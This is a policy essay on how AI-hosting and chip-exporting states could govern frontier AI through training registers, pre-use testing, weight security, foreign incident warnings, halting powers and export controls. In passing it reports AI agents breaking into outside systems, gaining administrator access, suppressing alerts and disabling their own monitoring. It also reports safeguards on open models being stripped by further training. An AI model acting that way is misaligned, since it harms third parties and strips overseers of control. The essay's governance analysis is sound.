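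Controls on weights, access and chips can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably can't prevent it permanently. Even a four-month delay would be worth having if people used it. If a new model finds a flaw in software that hospitals rely on, the software's maker may be able to fix it in that time, but only if the AI developer or the host state reports it to them.

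## What a host state would have to commit to

Any government can say that it supervises frontier AI responsibly. Other countries can hold it to this only if it has promised to do particular things by particular times. For a host state, reasonable care comes down to six commitments:

- know which developers are training frontier models on its territory
- require tests before a developer uses a model internally, and again before release
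- set a security level for the weights and inspect it
- make developers report incidents, and warn any foreign government affected
- keep the power to halt training or deployment
- give foreign victims a remedy.

This list adapts duties that states already accept for satellites, ships and pulp mills. No treaty contains it, and governments would have to negotiate the exact thresholds and deadlines.

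### The rules in December 2026

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. In June, Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a framework for early access to models. Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework covers models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

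In September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

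Some US states have gone further. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules, and Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. But US states cannot make treaties, and the federal government is responsible for the whole country under international law.

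The EU's AI Act has the most complete binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission, not the French government, supervises Mistral's models under the Act. China requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The UK has no frontier AI law, but its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers.

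| Commitment | United States | China | EU with France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know developers and training runs | Voluntary federally; New York registers large developers, not runs | Binding for public services; none for training runs | Binding for large models meant for the EU market | None |
| Test before internal use and release | Voluntary federally; California binds developers to their own plans | Binding before public release; none for internal use | Binding for models on the market; internal use only partly covered | Voluntary |
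| Secure the weights | Voluntary federally; California binds developers to their own plans | Binding general cybersecurity law; no level for weights | Binding, but the Act asks only for "adequate" protection | Voluntary |
| Report incidents | Voluntary federally; binding in California | Binding, to Chinese authorities | Binding, to the Commission | None for frontier AI |
| Warn foreign governments | None | None | None outside the EU | None |
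| Halt training or deployment | No law made for it; export controls used in June | Binding for public services | Binding for models on the EU market | None for frontier AI |
| Provide a remedy abroad | General law only | General law only | General law, plus strict product liability for individuals | General law only |

US federal law could change in 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Democrats will then control Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press,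 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a bill he opposed would need the support of many Republicans.

The voluntary accord is faster than legislation. Its signatories promised to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act, the strongest bill, would take effect 18 months after it passed. Washington could use the accord as a stopgap, but a company could later abandon its commitments without breaking the law.

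Federal action can also leave a country with fewer rules. A Utah bill would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The White House called it "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A federal government may prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but if it blocks the state rules before adopting its own, it has less evidence of its diligence than before.

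### Knowing who is training what

A host state would have to commit to keeping an up-to-date record of every training run above a set size on its territory. The record would include each run's developer, data centre and planned amount of compute, and a person who can stop the run. Developers would register a run before starting it. Data-centre operators would separately report any customer renting enough chips for such a run, so officials could notice a developer that had not registered.

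The choice of compute threshold affects which models a law covers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that they will. California's law and the FRONTIER Act, one of the three federal bills, start at 10²⁶. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, is above the EU threshold but below the American one. Twenty thousand H100s running at their theoretical peak speed would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶.

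A threshold based only on compute will miss some dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less training, especially through distillation. A host state therefore also needs the power to add a smaller model to the register when tests show it has a dangerous ability, as the Commission can under the AI Act.

The US executive order lets developers ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" but does not require them to ask. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had not published the resulting framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. US officials may know a lot about the leading companies informally, but other governments cannot tell whether those officials know about all of them.

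### Testing before anyone uses the model

Rules that apply only from release would not have covered the break-ins of 2026, which happened while OpenAI was training, testing or using its agents internally. A host state should therefore require tests before a developer gives a new model access to the internet or to the company's own systems, or uses it to help build the next model. People who did not build the model should check whether it can break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon, evade monitoring or do AI research without human help. They should repeat the tests before release. The government should choose some of the tests and see all the results.

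An outsider could judge compliance by comparing the date of the test report with the date employees first used the model. If the report is dated later, the developer broke the rule. The host state also broke it if nobody in government noticed.

Testing an agent can cause harm because testers have to let it try things. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment that OpenAI had intended to be isolated. Testers should start with no connection to outside systems and add access in stages, while someone who can end the test watches the logs.

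They should also look at how an agent does its work. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. He says earlier tests checked only whether the booking was right and could miss a serious mistake along the way. An agent that broke into a health portal and returned the correct statistics would pass such a test.

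The executive order does not require any of this. Its 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, so the developer may already have used the model internally for months. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities. California's law is better on this point because large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries. But they choose their own methods, and the state does not have to approve the results. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models inside the companies before both internal and external use.

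A government also needs people who can do the work. The US testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. That would buy fewer than 300 H100 chips at their release price. In November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, which could bring the centre more money and attention but also make its findings easier to soften.

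Outside auditors can fill part of the gap, but the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and does not set a common testing method. Developers can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. A host state needs enough staff and chips to repeat a sample of the tests, and it should be able to bar an auditor that missed something obvious.

### Protecting the weights

The most widely used scale for securing model weights comes from RAND, a US research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) sets out five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

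| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
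| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The cost of an attack rises tenfold from level 1 to level 2 and a hundredfold from level 4 to level 5. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet reach level 5 and that developers would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Developers' statements since then have mostly concerned the middle of the scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the measures should stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That claim comes close to level 3 without fully meeting it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended levels 2 to 4 as targets, depending on what a model could do, rather than claiming the company had reached them. No leading developer has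 publicly claimed level 5.

The EU requires developers to protect their models adequately, and its voluntary code of practice expects them to guard against outside criminals and insiders. California requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to do what they described. Neither publishes a rating of any company's security, so other countries have to rely on what the companies say.

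RAND describes human attackers, but a developer's own AI agents now have to be counted as insiders too. In a lawsuit discussed below, California alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's internal infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. If so, an agent might have been able to copy model weights, or let someone else copy them, without an outside attacker having to spend a million dollars.

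A host state should set the required security level before training starts, based on what the developer expects the model to be able to do, and raise it if tests show the model can do more. Level 3 is a reasonable minimum for a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals. It would not be enough for a model that could do most AI research by itself, because such a model would interest the most capable states. At least once a year, inspectors should try to steal the weights or a harmless file stored in the same way. If they succeed, the developer should have to stop work on the model until it has fixed the weakness. The government could publish the date of each inspection and the level it confirmed, but not the full results, which would help thieves.

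### Reporting an incident to the right government

Suppose a US developer is testing an agent in December 2026. On day 0, the agent breaks into a server at Kenya's foreign ministry and reads some emails but does no damage. Nobody at the company has to check the logs by a set date, and an engineer comes across the break-in on day 20.

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the deadline would be day 35. But the term mainly covers deaths, injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Reading a ministry's emails would probably not count. New York will allow only 72 hours, but its definition is similar.

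At a meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up after the accord, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force plans a system for early warnings of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks. It discussed no new rules at the meeting. A developer that kept quiet might anger the White House, but it would not break a reporting law.

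None of these rules requires anyone to tell Kenya. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. Conner finds it unclear whether the federal framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

It would not help much either if the developer or the ministry were in a different country. If the developer were Chinese, Chinese rules could require it to report a serious network incident to the authorities within four hours, but they do not require the authorities to warn the victim's government. If the ministry were Portuguese rather than Kenyan, the developer might have to report to the European Commission, though the AI Act largely excludes models still in testing.

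| Step | Present US rules | Six commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finds the break-in | Day 20, by chance | By day 3, because it must review test logs within three days |
| Developer tells the US government | No binding deadline | By day 4 |
| Developer tells California | Day 35, but only if the incident counts as critical | By day 4, through the same report |
| Someone tells Kenya | No deadline | By day 5 |
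| Developer stops similar tests | When it chooses | By day 4, until it understands the cause |
| Kenya gets a written account | No deadline | By day 19, with a fuller one by day 35 |

Reviewing the logs promptly would save the most time. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the break-in and another 29 to tell Australia. If a law had required only notice within two days of discovery, Australia would still not have heard until day 56. Developers can have software read the logs first and people check whatever looks suspicious, so three days for this review is demanding but not unreasonable.

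The duty to report should depend on the type of incident rather than the damage it caused, because three days after an incident nobody may know whether the AI agent copied anything or whether someone else can use the same flaw. A developer should report whenever its agent gets into an outside system without permission or disables its own monitoring, and whenever someone steals model weights or finds a serious way around safeguards. This would produce some reports about trivial incidents, but officials can sort them quickly if the form is short.

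The first warning to Kenya would contain what Kenya needs to protect itself: the server, the time, the flaw and how to tell whether the agent is still there. It should go to a contact who will read it at once. The UN has kept a directory of governments' contacts for cyber incidents since 2024, and using it is better than writing to a public email address. The developer should also be free to warn the ministry directly, without waiting for Washington.

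The host state's spies might also want to read a foreign ministry's emails or keep using the flaw. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and the director of the National Security Agency, a spy agency, decides which models the executive order covers. The host state should therefore promise not to use the emails or the flaw, and should make a body outside the intelligence services responsible for warning other countries.

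It is a lot to ask a host state to warn a victim that is a rival. The United States may not want to tell Russia how an American agent entered a Russian ministry. But if it says nothing, Russia might find the agent and take it for a deliberate US attack. In a short warning, the United States could describe the flaw and say that nobody ordered the break-in, while revealing little about how the model works. Russia may not believe the warning, but it is more likely to believe a warning on day 5 than an explanation after it has traced the attack itself.

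Hospitals and other possible targets need warnings about flaws that models discover, even before any agent has attacked them. The executive order created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, in cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not mention foreign operators. Kenyan hospitals often run the same software as American ones, so sharing a finished fix with foreign cyber agencies would take little extra work.

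### The power to halt

In June 2026, the US government used export controls against Anthropic and also got OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

Washington can therefore halt a release, but it has to rely on informal pressure and a law written for exports. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no criteria in the order for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. Without written criteria, a company cannot know what to prepare for, and another government cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. It is also unclear whether these powers cover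 a training run that involves no foreigners.

The Commission has a clearer power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the EU market, but it probably could not stop a training run in Paris before the developer had put any model on sale. Chinese regulators can order a public service to stop, and Chinese companies are unlikely to refuse an informal request to stop training.

To keep this commitment, a host state needs a law that names an official who can order a developer to stop training, internal use or release within hours. The official should have to give written reasons, and the order should lapse after two weeks unless a court confirms it. These limits protect developers from a government that wants to punish a critic or favour a competitor. They also help other countries, because a court would want to see evidence of danger.

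The developer has to be able to carry out a shutdown order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both US parties for compulsory kill switches. Such a switch has to work even when an agent resists it. According to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that relied on those alerts would not know when to use the switch if an agent suppressed them. Developers should rehearse a full shutdown every year, covering any agents on rented machines, and report how long it took.

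### A remedy for victims abroad

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI tested its models. The state wants a court to order changes at the company, take any profits it made through misconduct and impose penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. As of early December, no court had ruled on the claims.

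California's suit against OpenAI shows that a host state can act against a developer without a federal AI law. Its two claims rest on older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so far OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The penalties could be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements to customers, and its orders might matter more than the money.

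The complaint mentions the Australian government websites, but Australia is not a party to the case. Penalties would go to public funds in California. A court order to test more carefully would protect Australians as well as Californians, but it would not pay for Australia's investigation.

Foreign victims can sue for themselves. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). But a US court may send a foreigner's case to another country. After a small plane crashed in Scotland in 1976, relatives of the Scottish dead sued its American manufacturers in the United States. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to dismiss the case so that it could be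 heard in Scotland, and said that a foreign plaintiff's choice of court deserved less weight. A Kenyan hospital suing an AI developer could therefore have to sue at home, where it might struggle to obtain the developer's logs or to collect the money if it won.

The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and do not require the victim to prove fault. They apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so they would not cover an agent still in testing. They also compensate only individuals, so a hospital or a ministry could not claim under them.

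A host state would keep this commitment if it let foreign people, companies and governments sue its developers on the same terms as its own citizens. Victims should be able to see the incident report and the relevant logs, with a judge protecting any real trade secrets. Developers should carry insurance, because a small company could owe more in damages than it can pay. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Victims would then not have to show exactly what the engineers did wrong, which is the hardest part of many claims.

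### Weights that nobody can call back

A developer could meet all these requirements and still do lasting damage by publishing its model's weights. Suppose a French developer registers its training run, passes all the tests, and guards the weights at level 4 until it posts them online. Five weeks later, a student finds that a few hours of further training remove the safeguards and make the model good at attacking hospitals. The developer reports this within a day, France warns other countries, and the Commission orders a recall, but thousands of people already have copies.

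Although nobody concealed anything in this case, the testers examined only the developer's own model, and the danger came from what someone else could turn it into. Before an open release, testers should therefore remove the safeguards themselves and train the model further on dangerous tasks, spending about as much money as a criminal group could. They cannot try everything, so the developer should also offer the model remotely for some months before releasing it. If outsiders find a serious problem then, the developer can still switch the model off.

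Waiting has drawbacks, especially for a hospital that wants to run the model on its own machines, and there is pressure to publish sooner. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that US laboratories release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. It sensibly requires independent risk evaluations before each release, but a schedule puts pressure on the evaluators as the date approaches. If the tests leave real doubt about an open release, the host state should delay it, because it can permit the release later but cannot reverse it.

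## What a chip-exporting state would have to commit to

An exporting state has most of its influence before chips are delivered, so its commitments have to begin with each order. Suppose that in December 2026 a Malaysian company applies to buy 20,000 Nvidia H200s, which it plans to install near Kuala Lumpur and rent to AI developers. That number is at the low end of what a frontier project uses.

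A careful exporting state would find out who owns the company buying the chips and who its customers are, then attach security terms to the export licence. After delivery, it would check where the chips are and who is using them, and it would stop exports to a company that broke the terms. The United States already does some of this, mainly to keep China from getting the chips.

### From the first limits to the rule of November 2026

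The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that officials tightened the restrictions a year later because designers such as Nvidia were making chips that fell just below the performance limits. Officials also extended the restrictions to Middle Eastern countries and to Chinese companies abroad.

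The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced AI chips worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Until a new rule replaced it in November 2026, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy the chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese developers.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, US law required a licence for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule limits data centres that serve Chinese companies and adds Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries. The details may still change, because the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

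The Malaysian company therefore needs a licence. An American company with a data centre next door would not need one, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the company would have to report monthly.

### Checking the buyer and its customers

Under the November rule, the seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls them. Holland & Knight and Katten both read the rule as presuming that the seller knows the chips are for a prohibited use if the data centre will not answer. A seller therefore gains nothing by not asking. The questions must also go beyond the direct customer, because an Indonesian start-up might be training a model for a Chinese developer.

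Such enquiries can take years. Authorities investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the US government did not blacklist the company until late November 2026, as HeadTopics reports. For about seventeen months, a seller unaware of the suspicions could have kept supplying it. An exporting state could promise to suspend deliveries while it investigates, and to finish within a fixed time so that an innocent buyer does not wait for years.

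The rule's questions are about ownership, so a Brazilian developer with no Chinese owners could rent all 20,000 chips and train a model that nobody tests. To protect other countries, the seller would also have to ask who will supervise the training.

### What the licence can require

The US sets unusually detailed terms for chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would deny export licenses for chips like the H200. Since January 2026, officials have judged each application individually.

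The rule limits a chip's "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations it does each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Chips sold to China must score less than 21,000. The application must also meet these terms:

| Term | What it mainly protects |
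|---|---|
| Shipments of a chip to China may be at most half of those to US customers | The US lead |
| Sales may not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | The US lead |
| A US laboratory must confirm the chips' performance | The US lead |
| The sale may not break the rules on military users and uses | US national security |
| The buyer must screen remote users | US national security, though screening could also keep out known criminals |
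| The buyer must describe its physical security | Everyone, if it also keeps thieves away from the models |

The laboratory tests only the chips. Nobody has to test the models the buyer trains on them, secure those models' weights or report a break-in.

A licence could include such terms. For the Malaysian order, the United States could require the company to have any developer that rents more than 5,000 chips name an outside body to test its model, protect the weights to at least RAND's level 3, and agree to report incidents to the Malaysian government. At their ideal speed, 5,000 of these chips could do 10²⁵ operations in 23 days. The terms would protect a hospital in Kuala Lumpur as much as one in California.

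A foreign developer might suspect that American inspectors wanted to copy its model. The exporting state could reduce this suspicion by accepting tests from a competent institute in the developer's own country, as long as it could see how the institute ran them.

US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data cited by HeadTopics. Approval did not guarantee delivery, and Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. If all the chips had arrived, they would have been enough for several frontier projects, and the published terms would not have required anyone to test the resulting models.

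### Licence-free sales in the Gulf

The United States went further for the UAE in July 2026. A rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) now lets the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). To keep their approval, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

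The Commerce Department's stated reasons were the UAE's help against Iran, its trade and investment, and its own export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, citing reported concerns that technology could reach China. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that officials would no longer have the opportunity to debate sales to companies like G42. Ending licensing is convenient for buyers, but it also removes the government's regular chance to ask questions.

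Approval does not override US limits on particular uses of chips, including the November rule on data centres. G42 therefore appears to need permission before it rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group, but its state-owned company Humain plans another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

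### Security at the data centre

In October 2024 the United States created a programme to approve foreign data centres in advance. Officials could ask an operator about its customers and security, and the host country's government had to give assurances that the technology would be safe, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

The diffusion rule added further conditions. Under a version of the regulations on CustomsMobile, some approved companies had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and could keep no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside a list of allied countries.

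The November 2026 rule abolished this programme. Officials can still put security terms in individual licences, but those terms are usually confidential, so other governments cannot tell what a buyer has promised. An exporting state could publish its standard terms without revealing the layout of any building.

One useful term would limit how fast data can leave the cluster. A model in training is not yet serving customers, so the cluster needs to send out very little data. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, a thief would need more than six months to copy a 2.1-terabyte file of weights over the network. The cap would not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the data centre would still need guards and locked servers.

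### Finding out where the chips are

After delivery, the exporter can ask the buyer to confirm that it still has the chips, but this is unreliable if the buyer has secretly sold them. The exporter can also send inspectors or have the chips respond to a signal. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would allow all three methods, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

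A location check by signal could work like this:

1. A trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 kilometres away, so the round trip would take 25 milliseconds by fibre and 17 even by radio. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't shorten the time the signal needs to travel.

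A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be busy. A chip that doesn't respond could be broken, in storage or in China. A circle with a 500-kilometre radius around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore, so a single server cannot show which country a chip is in, let alone which building. If someone extracted a missing chip's secret key, another device in Malaysia could respond in the chip's place.

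Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chips. A Chinese developer could rent all 20,000 over the internet, and every chip would pass.

The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it but put nothing in writing.

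On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track chips' locations for US government audits. Some tracking is therefore possible, but it may not stop a determined smuggler, because the owner of a machine can usually tamper with software more easily than with a check built into the chip.

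Inspections can fill some of the gaps if the buyer does not know when they will happen. A company that knew the date could borrow servers for the day or hide what it should not have. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" audits.

Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of all of them. At eight chips each, the Malaysian company has 2,500 servers. If a tenth of them were missing, the chance that a random sample of 44 would include none of the missing ones would be 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. If only one in a hundred were missing, inspectors would need to check several hundred to be equally sure of noticing. They should choose the serial numbers themselves, and they should switch the servers on because an empty case looks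 much like a full one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps export control officers in the UAE, but it did not say how many when it announced the July rule. A pair of inspectors making one visit a week could check about 25 data centres twice a year. A hundred data centres would need eight inspectors, a small expense for a trade worth billions of dollars.

### Resale and smuggling

The Malaysian company could also sell the chips to someone else in Malaysia, who might then send them to China. Under the November rule, a later transfer can need US permission even if the new owner had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

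Nobody knows how many buyers break such rules. If smuggled H100s explained the whole $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian customs records, the gap would represent about 94,000 chips at their release price, or fewer after counting the price of the rest of each server. That estimate is within the range of tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips reported for 2024 alone, but it covers only one smuggling route.

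HeadTopics reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, in a smuggling case. Charges do not establish guilt, but these suggest that investigators should look at sellers as well as buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long said that there is no evidence of chip smuggling to China. He once said that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack, but smugglers could ship one with false papers.

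Malaysia can help because it can get information that American officials can't. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. With those figures, officials could spot a company that reported all its chips were in use while its data centre used far too little power to run them.

### Watching who rents the chips

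The Malaysian company could rent up to about 750 of its H200s, nearly 4% of them, to Chinese customers under the November rule, unless its licence set a lower limit.

The rule counts data centres that work together as one site, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between them. However, a Chinese customer could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies. The chips would be awkward to use for one large training run, but they could run several hundred copies of a finished model.

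The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products, videos or other content. This leaves out ordinary online shops, but the same chips could be used at other times to train a model. To confirm that a customer qualifies, the seller would need the operator's records of what ran on the chips, not just the customer's description of its business.

A data centre's customers can also change. If the Malaysian company started with Brazilian developers and took on a large Chinese one in 2028, it would need permission at that point, even though the chips had been in place for more than a year. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the seller must tell the buyer about this condition. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

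The bureau also claims that an older rule has always covered chips bought for data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies remotely. It advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks the bureau's claims about past deals could be challenged. An exporting state that wants buyers to accept its terms should state them clearly before the sale.

For safety, the size of a training run matters more than the customer's nationality. An exporting state could therefore ask for the same reports that a host state needs on large compute rentals, and have inspectors check them against the operator's records. The reports could leave out the customer's data and code.

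### After a breach

Suppose inspectors find that 2,000 of the chips are missing. Washington can blacklist the company, but that only blocks future shipments. The company still has 18,000 chips, and it may not need new ones for years.

The exporter would have more influence if it delivered the order in stages. It could send 5,000 chips, inspect them, and release the next 5,000 only if the company had kept its promises. This would delay the project, so it makes more sense for a new company than for one with a good record.

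Penalties should also be proportionate to the breach. A late report might deserve a warning, while a refused inspection might justify halting deliveries and secret resale might justify blacklisting the company. The exporting state should say in advance how a company could get off the blacklist. Otherwise, a blacklisted company would have no reason to cooperate.

The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and blacklisting for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat may persuade a government to investigate its companies, but penalizing all of Malaysia would also harm hospitals and researchers who had done nothing wrong.

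### The bills in Congress

Three bills on chip exports were close to becoming law in early December 2026. According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock. The committee version gave the department up to a year to impose this.
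- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines to China, including machines from US allies.

The House of Representatives has separately passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department require a licence for remote use of chips that could seriously endanger US security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This would largely settle whether the department's export powers cover computing power. None of the provisions described in these reports would require a buyer to test its models or secure its weights.

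### The other exporting states

Under the Match Act, US officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply US controls to the allies' companies. Eastland reports that a late change would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has an economic reason to resist.

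The allies have no equivalent of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, and they also face legal limits. EU law sets a common list of goods that need an export licence, and a member state such as the Netherlands may add others for reasons of public security or human rights.

World trade law, which applies to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, generally forbids bans and quotas on exports. One exception allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, if they do not discriminate unfairly between countries. Another allows some measures to protect a state's essential security interests, for example in wartime or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that it could review whether a government had met the security exception's conditions.

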